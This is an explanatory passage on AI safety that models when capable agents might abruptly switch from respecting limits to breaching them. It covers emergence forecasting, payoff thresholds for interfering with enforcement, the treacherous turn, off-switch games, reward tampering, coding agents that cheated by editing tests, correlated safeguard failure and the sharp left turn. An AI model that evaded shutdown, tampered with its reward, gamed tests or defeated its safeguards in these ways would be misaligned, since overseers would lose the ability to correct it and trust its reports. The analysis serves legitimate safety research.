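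Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to learning in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and 18,000 properties, such as "walk" and "stoic". Each entity has only some of the properties, and each training sentence links an entity to a property. If the model has seen "man" with both "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk", a path of three links joins "lawyer" to "stoic". The model can then infer that "lawyer" and "stoic" are a valid pair without having seen them together.

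For $E$ entities and $K$ properties, percolation theory puts the threshold at about $\sqrt{EK}$ links. With $E$ fixed, quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the training needed before the model begins to generalise. The timing did follow the square root of $K$ when the researchers tested whether the model matched entities with valid properties. But on a related task, unscrambling sentences, it followed $K^{3/2}$, which they could not explain. The theory therefore predicts how one threshold moves in a toy language, but the researchers have not tested it on models trained on ordinary text.

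### The dispute over emergent abilities

Large language models seemed to show such jumps too. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ floating-point operations, when scores rose sharply. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities, but warned that marking only exact answers as correct might hide gradual progress.

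In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each token (a word or part of a word) right with probability $p$, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens exactly right with probability about $p^L$, as in a chain of actions. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps in performance became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original measure. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

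This argument explains why a breach might be sudden, but the breach would still be sudden, because an agent either gets past its enforcement or doesn't, with nothing like the partial credit a teacher can give for a sum. The argument is useful to a developer because it suggests that something measurable rises smoothly beneath the sudden change.

Critics replied that a smooth measure may improve without any gain in the relevant skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option has an average penalty of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% has a penalty of 0.75, although it is no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one.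 Lubana and colleagues make a similar point about digit-by-digit scoring, which treats 22 and 11 as equally good answers to 10 + 11.

### Predicting the jumps

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) later re-examined 46 language tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. A review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the measure carefully reduces this irregularity but does not eliminate it.

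Chance accounts for some of the remaining sudden jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition. At each size, they varied only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly could not. The share of models that could do so generally grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of performance, which is evidence that scoring doesn't cause all such jumps. In this setting, a developer training one large model could forecast only the probability that it would gain the ability.

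Individual skills can also appear abruptly within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of up to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random seeds for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, so even a continuous measure of the answer would have given little warning. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the version just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

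Measuring a model's internals might give more warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 identically configured small models and looked for the component that attends to the previous word, a known building block of the ability to continue repeated patterns. The time it formed almost perfectly predicted when the full ability would appear, with a median lead of about 15% of training. But in another artificial language, where attending to the previous word was useful in itself, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability was blocked. Combining it with measures of other parts of the mechanism removed the false alarms.

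The most practical advance is in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, where van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words, so that even small models score above zero. They then fit a single curve to model size and amount of help, and use it to predict how a larger model would do with no help. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, they predicted a large model's score of 25.9% on school maths problems to within three percentage points, while the usual method was 13 points too low. Across several benchmarks and families of models, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

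### Forecasting a breach from its steps

These results suggest that developers could forecast a breach by measuring how reliably an agent performs each step and multiplying the probabilities. Even under ideal conditions, the forecast would be rough. If a developer knows only that $p$ is between 0.87 and 0.93, the chance of completing 20 steps could be anywhere from 6% to 23%. The forecast is worse if the developer averages reliability across different steps. An agent that completes 19 of the steps 99% of the time and can never do the twentieth has an average reliability of 0.94, which suggests a 29% chance of success when the real chance is zero. If it then learns to do the missing step 99% of the time, as abruptly as Baherwani and colleagues' models learned theirs, the chance jumps to 82%.

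A more basic difficulty is that the developer must know the steps in advance. Van Adrichem and colleagues need worked solutions or a stronger model to produce their hints, and Howe needs to know an ability's building blocks. A developer who knew every step of a possible breach would usually do better to block one than to forecast the whole chain. Routes that nobody has listed are more worrying. An agent with a $p = 0.9$ chance of success at each step has a 12% chance of completing the known 20-step route but a 59% chance of completing an overlooked five-step route.

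The multiplication also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum and gave them all the numbers they needed. The larger models were almost perfect on the first step, yet the best of those tested without written reasoning fell below a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 steps. A forecast based on the first step would have been far too high. Seeing their own earlier mistakes also made the models more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, so changing how a model is run can considerably increase the number of steps it can complete.

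Forecasts can also be too low. If an agent with $p = 0.8$ can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, each step's reliability rises to 0.96. Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%, although it is no better at any single attempt. Forecasts can also be too low when reliability varies between targets. Suppose an agent's reliability per step is 0.99 on half of its targets and 0.81 on the rest. Using the average of 0.9 gives a 12% chance of completing 20 steps, but the true average chance is about 42%.

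In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data suggested that the rate falls as a task continues. For a task ten times as long as one an agent completes half the time, a constant rate implies a 0.1% chance of success. The falling rate Hamilton estimated implies about 6%.

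But the failure rate may not really fall within any one task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these differences alone can make a constant or even a rising rate look like a falling one. Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed at it twice as to succeed once at a task twice as long. In an earlier release of METR's data, results for five leading models suggested that the rate rises within a task, while in a later release the answer depended on how researchers had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that researchers cannot check with the data, and Zhao concludes that settling the question would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

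## Why an agent may switch from respecting a limit to acting on it

The arithmetic of chains and repeated attempts applies to agents that try to breach their limits at every opportunity. An agent may instead try only when it expects to gain. Its behaviour can then change abruptly while its skill improves slowly, because a small improvement can be enough to make trying the better option.

### A threshold in the chance of success

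Suppose an agent gets 1 for respecting a limit, 3 for successfully interfering with its enforcement, and −5 for trying and failing, perhaps because its developers then retrain it. If its chance of success is $q$, interference is worth on average

$$3q - 5(1-q) = 8q - 5$$

This is greater than 1, the value of complying, when $q$ is above 0.75. An agent that always takes the better option never interferes at $q = 0.70$ and always interferes at $q = 0.80$. An error rate measured below the threshold, like the $\varepsilon$ of a fixed policy, gives no information about behaviour above it.

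If compliance is worth $c$, success $s$ and failure $-f$, acting against the limit has the higher expected value once the chance of success exceeds $(c+f)/(s+f)$. Increasing the penalty for failure from 5 to 15 can raise this threshold from 0.75 to 0.89. But if success is worth more than compliance, the threshold stays below 1 for any finite penalty, so a harsher penalty delays the switch without ruling it out.

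At the threshold, both options are worth exactly 1 to the agent, so switching between them makes almost no difference to it. The switch matters a great deal to the developer, though, because interference goes from never happening to succeeding about three times in four.

Real agents are less consistent than this. A common way to model noisy choice makes the probability of interfering depend on how much better interference is:

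$$P(\text{interfere}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(8q-6)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the agent is equally likely to pick either option, and as $\beta$ grows the agent comes closer to always picking the better one.

| Chance of success $q$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
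| 0.70 | 40% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

How abruptly the agent fails therefore depends on $\beta$. A noisy agent gives its developers plenty of warning. At $\beta = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, it interferes in one case in eight, and half of those attempts fail. At $\beta = 20$, an agent just below the threshold interferes in about one case in 3,000. Because $\beta$ multiplies the payoffs, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so an agent that seems erratic when little is at stake may be predictable when a lot is.

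Differences between opportunities can also smooth the curve. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but $q$ varies between situations and is spread evenly within 0.2 of its average. The agent does better by interfering in 37.5% of situations when the average is 0.70, and in 62.5% when it is 0.80. This is close to the curve for the noisy agent with $\beta = 1$, so a developer can't tell from the overall rate alone which kind of agent they have. In any one situation, though, the consistent agent still switches all at once, and so does every copy of it.

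### How current models respond to incentives

Experiments on cheating give a rough idea of how consistent current models are. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or changed its code to satisfy the bad test. In half the runs, the agents saw a notice that a human auditor would review every change.

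If agents weigh the chance of getting caught, the notice should reduce cheating. Cheating fell from 97% of runs to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3. The DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated in about two-thirds of runs with or without the notice, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run, and two Claude models never cheated. In the pre-registered test, which covered five of the seven models, the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

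Other results fit the incentive account even less well. Among the three registered models that cheated, a threat of shutdown should have raised the stakes but left the cheating rate almost unchanged. Repeated criticism raised it from 68% to 86%. When agents were given one added sentence instructing them to follow the specification and report any conflict, none cheated in 280 runs. Much of the cheating probably came from how the models interpreted conflicting instructions rather than from a calculation about risk. But little was at stake in these tasks, so the results may be weak evidence about an agent with more to gain.

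A switch can also occur within a single run, when an agent discovers that interference works. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with a memory that carried over between games. Three of the five models cheated, often after several games of winning and losing. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The threshold predicts this if discovering an exploit suddenly raises the agent's estimate of $q$. But the model may simply be repeating the earlier cheating it sees in its memory.

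### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most worrying version of such a switch in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines that driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then see the same trend in a more general AI they are testing in a closed environment, and they release it, with disastrous results.

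Bostrom calls this switch the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own goals without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. The record of cooperation that reassured everyone was accurate, but it covered only the period before that point. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

The noisy-choice formula reproduces this record if agents become more consistent as they become more capable. Suppose the first generation has $q = 0.50$ and $\beta = 1$, the second has $q = 0.65$ and $\beta = 5$, and the third has $q = 0.70$ and $\beta = 20$. The interference rate falls from 12% to 1.8% and then to 0.03%. A fourth generation, with $q = 0.80$ and the same $\beta$ as the third, interferes 99.97% of the time.

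A treacherous turn can follow strategic deception, but it can also follow sincere cooperation by an agent that is still weak. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that trade may serve an agent better than conflict until it can take what it wants by force. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Anyone who had inspected its plans earlier would have found nothing wrong, because it had not yet thought of using electrodes.

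The argument is weaker if agents overestimate their chance of success, $q$. An agent that overestimates $q$ by 0.2 starts interfering when its true chance is 0.55, and its developers see 45% of its attempts fail. An agent that underestimates $q$ by the same amount waits until its true chance is 0.95, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed. Abrupt failure without warning therefore requires an agent that judges $q$ accurately or too cautiously and has never practised on the real enforcement.

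### Deferring to an off-switch

In the threshold model, the agent has a goal its developers don't share. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) removes that conflict and finds that an agent can still switch from respecting a limit to acting on it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass its off-switch, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

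If the human stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

compared with its best alternative. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is uncertain about its goal therefore has a reason to keep its off-switch working. But this holds only if it treats the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If it models the human as an ordinary part of its environment who presses the switch at random, it never strictly prefers to wait.

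*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If it thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

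When asking gains this little, even rare miscommunication can make it worse than not asking. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's yes into a no, or the reverse. If this happens with probability $e$, asking is worth $18 - 26e$ in the first case and $40.5 - 41e$ in the second. Booking without asking becomes the better choice once $e$ exceeds 31% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

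Suppose $e$ stays at 5% while the assistant gradually learns that Alice likes expensive hotels, so the whole range moves upwards. The assistant keeps asking until it is about 81% sure she wants the hotel, and then it stops asking altogether, even though its goal has not changed and its knowledge has grown smoothly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar boundary for a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and suppose the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

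$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of informed correction, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow $U$. The second is the cost of being overruled at random, as if by lightning. When $\Delta$ falls below zero, the robot stops waiting. It acts at once if $\mu$ is positive and switches itself off if $\mu$ is negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

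Bypassing the human isn't always a failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. The danger is an overconfident robot that stops deferring to humans too early. Designers can't avoid this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because then it wouldn't be much use to them.

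The guarantee can also fail in other ways. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information can do better by not deferring, even to a rational human. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfect human keeps its off-switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. If the robot can learn what people want another way, it may disable the switch first and find out afterwards.

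Neth's most relevant objection concerns the agent's view of itself. The case for deferring resembles a theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, but the theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An advanced agent would probably realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong, and could then rationally refuse information. An agent that stops treating its own reasoning as separate from the world may therefore lose a reason to defer.

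### From learning about reward to controlling it

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent could come to interfere with its reward just by learning what the reward means. For example, an assistant whose user types in a score every evening can explain its past scores in two ways. Under one hypothesis, $\mu^{\text{dist}}$, reward measures how satisfied the user is, and under the other, $\mu^{\text{prox}}$, it is whatever number reaches the assistant's memory. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until someone interferes with the number.

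The argument that the assistant will eventually interfere has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of $\mu^{\text{prox}}$.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias against $\mu^{\text{prox}}$.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test is cheap whichever is true.
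5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. This includes taking lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win, including a contest with people who want their controls back.

The assistant could run the test by altering one evening's score. If it receives a high reward even though the user is unhappy, it can reject $\mu^{\text{dist}}$. No observation can refute $\mu^{\text{prox}}$, because the assistant learns only from the number it receives. Its best plan is then to keep that number high and stop anyone from correcting it.

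The value of the test depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Suppose it gives $\mu^{\text{prox}}$ a 1% chance, controlling the score would gain 0.5 per step, and running the test would lose 1. The expected gain exceeds this loss once the assistant plans more than 200 steps ahead, since $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 200 = 1$. An assistant that plans 1,000 steps ahead would therefore tamper with its score, while one that plans 100 steps ahead would not. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one remedy for this reason, along with training agents to imitate people or to avoid risk, though they have concerns about each.

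Some premises are more likely to hold than others. An agent that has only played chess might well have a strong bias against $\mu^{\text{prox}}$, because a hypothesis about winning games is simpler than one about a computer that records wins. The bias should be weaker in an agent that works with computers and people every day. A barrier that actually keeps the reward out of reach would make the fifth premise false, whatever the agent believes.

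The argument describes how sufficiently advanced agents eventually behave, but not how quickly they reach that point. It applies only when all six premises hold, so an agent that has long met five of them without causing problems could change its behaviour abruptly once it meets the sixth.

### Turner's objection

The researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and he disputes the idea that trained agents try to obtain it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and carrying rubbish, not thoughts about the button. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

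Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many children as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with reward during training, such as tidying up.

He limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards instead of planning with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doesn't think real training approaches AIXI in the limit. He qualified the claim in 2025, saying he had not appreciated that a language model can already think about reward when RL begins, having learned about it from text. RL might then strengthen those thoughts, and measurements of reward-seeking during training can help answer whether it does.

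Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward. Suppose an agent gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what counts as success and do whatever raises the score. An agent that has learned this strategy might apply it to its own training too, or it might generalise less broadly and use the strategy only in games, as most people do.

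Even if Turner is right, an agent may have a reason to tamper. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. If the tidying robot took control of the button for this reason, it would be protecting its goal of tidying, but its developers would lose their means of correcting it. The threshold in $q$ depends on how much interference is worth to the agent, whatever its reason for interfering.

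### Sudden shifts in simulated agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the classic experiment on capability and sudden misbehaviour, which predates the current generation of AI agents. They wrote nine proxy rewards that each differed somewhat from the true goal and used them to train small neural networks in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then checked how well the trained agents met the true goal.

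They varied capability mainly by changing the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the cars' controls, and how much testing informed the COVID policymaker.

| Setting | Proxy rewards | True reward fell in larger models | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
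| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the true goal was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

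Insulin dosing also went wrong, but gradually. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive than a cost-conscious patient would want. The change may have been gradual because an agent can increase a dose a little at a time, whereas a car either merges or doesn't.

The result also depended on how the researchers varied capability. One Riverraid proxy did no harm as they made networks larger, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

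Some of the apparent abruptness may be due to chance, since separate training runs can differ sharply even at the same model size. Pan and colleagues had only 10 to 23 clearly labelled policies per task for a later test of automatic detectors, which compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Every detector scored barely above chance, or below it, on at least one task.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, help explain why a new ability can do harm. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy score can never lower the true score, and prove that, apart from trivial cases, no proxy is unhackable across all possible policies. A proxy can still be safe for an agent with few options. In one of their examples, cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen has true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each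 room. A robot with time for only one room scores 1 whichever it picks, so it can't raise its score by choosing a worse room. A faster robot can raise its score from 1 to 2 by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen, which lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5.

None of Pan and colleagues' tasks involved altering the reward function, so their results concern badly written rewards, not tampering. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between the two imprecise, because a designer could in principle write a reward function that penalises every form of tampering. Pan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that optimisers can change strategy abruptly, but it does not show whether they would do so to interfere with the enforcement of their limits.

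### Why stronger models may hack less

Recent coding benchmarks seem to suggest the opposite. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed many more of the hidden ones. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Weaker models more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

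An agent can therefore have a large gap without changing its tests. If the gap shrinks as models get stronger, that is good evidence that stronger models build better software, but only weak evidence that they wouldn't tamper with the mechanisms that enforce their limits.

SpecBench contains an example of a switch. A search program guided a coding agent by keeping the candidates with the best scores on the visible tests. One candidate was a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another looked up precomputed answers in a table, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table. A rule that always selects the highest score behaves like an agent with a very large $\beta$.

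*EvilGenie* (2025) comes closer to measuring tampering, because its agents could alter their tests. Reward hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems, but it may have moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) supports that possibility. Across eight models and 20 tasks, attempts to cheat were most widespread on tasks at the limit of what the models could solve. Cheating need not involve tampering, though, since agents edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 runs with recorded cheating.

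A small change to the threshold model reconciles these results with abrupt failure. Let compliance be worth $h$, the agent's chance of solving the task honestly, instead of 1. Interference now pays when

$$q > \frac{5+h}{8}$$

An agent with $q = 0.70$ interferes when $h$ is below 0.6 and complies when it is above. As the agent gets better at a fixed set of tasks, $h$ rises and interference becomes rarer. But $q$, its chance of interfering successfully, may rise too, and once $q$ passes 0.75, the agent does better by interfering even on tasks it can always solve honestly. On a benchmark of such tasks, a perfectly consistent agent would switch from never interfering at $q = 0.74$ to always interfering at $q = 0.76$.

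## What changes when an agent models its own situation

An agent can estimate its chance $q$ of getting past its enforcement only if it represents that enforcement. For retraining and shutdown, it must also represent itself, because those limits work by changing or stopping the agent. An agent that gains this self-knowledge could begin to weigh whether to interfere with limits it had never considered, which is why some people expect the separation assumption to fail all at once.

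### An agent missing from its own world

Rob Bensinger, writing on the forum LessWrong, used two programs to illustrate an agent that cannot model its own situation. Alice is the agent, Everett is the environment, and each affects the other only by sending it bits. Alice may learn exactly how Everett responds to every message, but all her hypotheses have the form "if I send this, I will get that back", so none of them can describe Everett rewriting her program or stopping it. An AI limited to such hypotheses could not consider that a volcano might destroy it or that a pill might change its memories. Its programmers would have to list each danger in advance and tell it which sights to avoid.

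Bensinger contrasts Alice with Cai, a robot that lives in a world of coloured tiles and is itself made of tiles. Cai forms hypotheses about which tiles do its sensing and which hold its goals. If it concludes that its actions depend on a particular tile, it has a reason to protect that tile, even though nobody warned it of the danger. The same kind of hypothesis covers a broken motor, an altered goal and a falling anvil. On this account, moving from Alice's way of thinking to Cai's makes a class of plans available together, including plans to avoid retraining or shutdown.

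Despite her blind spot, Alice could still learn to seize a reward button, as AIXI could, because the button is outside her. An agent can also tamper without understanding that it has done so. Bensinger suggests that a dualist agent told to make paperclips might alter its own camera to show paperclips and treat this as a way of changing the world. One of his readers hoped the blind spot could be a safeguard, since a dualist AI that reprogrammed nearby computers to gain power might overwrite itself. Bensinger replied that he didn't understand the mistakes of such agents well enough to rely on them.

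Another reader pointed out that people begin as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and injuries affect the mind. They learn this bit by bit, and someone who knows that alcohol clouds judgement may not know that a fever can too. If an agent learns about its grader, its monitor and its off-switch separately, each lesson weakens one limit and the failure is gradual. Language models also differ from Alice because they train on text that describes language models, graders and retraining. But a model may not connect that general knowledge to its own situation at a given moment.

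### One insight that defeats several limits

Developers often rely on several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all $n$ fail together is $0.1^n$. Now suppose instead that in 1% of cases the agent realises that its limits are parts of the world it can act on, and that this realisation defeats every safeguard. For each safeguard to keep its overall failure rate of 10%, it must fail in one in 11 of the remaining cases, so the chance that all of them fail is

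$$0.01 + 0.99 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^n$$

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% chance of the shared insight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

With four safeguards, the shared cause makes total failure about 100 times as likely, and adding two more safeguards barely helps. A developer who tests each safeguard separately would measure a 10% failure rate with or without the shared cause. The difference appears only in tests of all the safeguards together. In 1,000 such trials with four safeguards, the developer should expect about ten total failures if there is a shared cause, and probably none if there isn't.

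As agents improve, the chance of total failure also grows differently in the two cases. If an agent gets better at defeating each safeguard separately, so that every failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance that four independent safeguards all fail rises from 0.01% to 0.16%. If the chance of the shared insight rises from 1% to 50%, the chance of total failure rises from 1% to about 50%.

Whether this argument applies depends on the kind of safeguard. An insight can defeat a trained habit, such as deferring to the user, because the habit works only as long as the agent goes along with it. An insight alone can't open a locked file or reach a monitor on another machine. Suppose two of the four safeguards are habits that share the 1% weakness, and the other two are barriers that each fail independently 10% of the time, whatever the agent understands. Both habits then fail 1.8% of the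 time and both barriers 1% of the time, so the chance that all four fail is about one in 5,500. That is roughly twice the chance if all four were independent, but far lower than the one in 99 for four habits.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction of such a joint failure comes from *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (Soares, 2022). Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds, where it learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English. It also learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for shutdown, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, as practice for limiting its side effects. It answers moral questions well too, so OpenMind concludes that the alignment problem was easy. Then the AI becomes able to operate far outside the situations it trained in. Its skills carry over, but its willingness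 to be shut down and its restraint do not. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, because those lessons work everywhere. He sees nothing comparable that draws an agent's goals towards those of its developers. A capable agent can usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it keeps running, so an agent that plans well has a reason to get around any training that taught it to accept shutdown. His main example is that humans, whom evolution selected for reproducing, invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

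Soares's view is hard to test. He says that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against it, because he expects AI systems to do well on such measures before the turn. He accepts that people who doubt him will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his model. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

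The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines the term as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains while alignment properties that held earlier fail to do so. Despite the name, this could take years, with limits failing in one domain after another. Researchers who tried to make the scenario more precise treated a sudden transition as possible but not essential. They thought one could happen if, for example, an AI's skills improved steadily while it lacked the knowledge of its own training and deployment needed to use them fully. Once it gained that knowledge, all its other skills would become more useful at the same time.

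### The argument about evolution

Quintin Pope, one of Soares's critics, argues that we can learn nothing about AI from the human case. He estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates a second, or roughly 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In other species, almost all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Culture lets humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

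Pope argues that the human leap was sharp because evolution had wasted nearly all the learning taking place. AI developers already put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope does think AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects those processes to leave time for experiments and existing alignment methods to keep working. To support this, he compares eight alignment methods with 11 technical advances, such as better training recipes, and predicts no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. However, those advances changed how people trained models, and none involved a model working out how its own limits operate.

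In *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, a later review of the debate, Byrnes (2025) accepts much of Pope's case against the evolution analogy but still concludes that a turn is likely. Byrnes says that open-ended progress needs three things: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Pope's argument covers how people pass on ideas but not how they select and accumulate them. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that public AI models could not yet do all three to any significant degree. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but he had set mathematics apart because software can check a proof. He was more concerned with fields such as law and military strategy, which have no comparable way to check ideas.

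Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She makes them like sweet food and dislike pain, checks that they behave as intended in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, she finds contraception, ice cream and video games. People have much the same brains as before, but they have used them to create options that Ev never tested. An AI that can keep learning on its own might likewise move itself outside the conditions in which its developers tested its limits.

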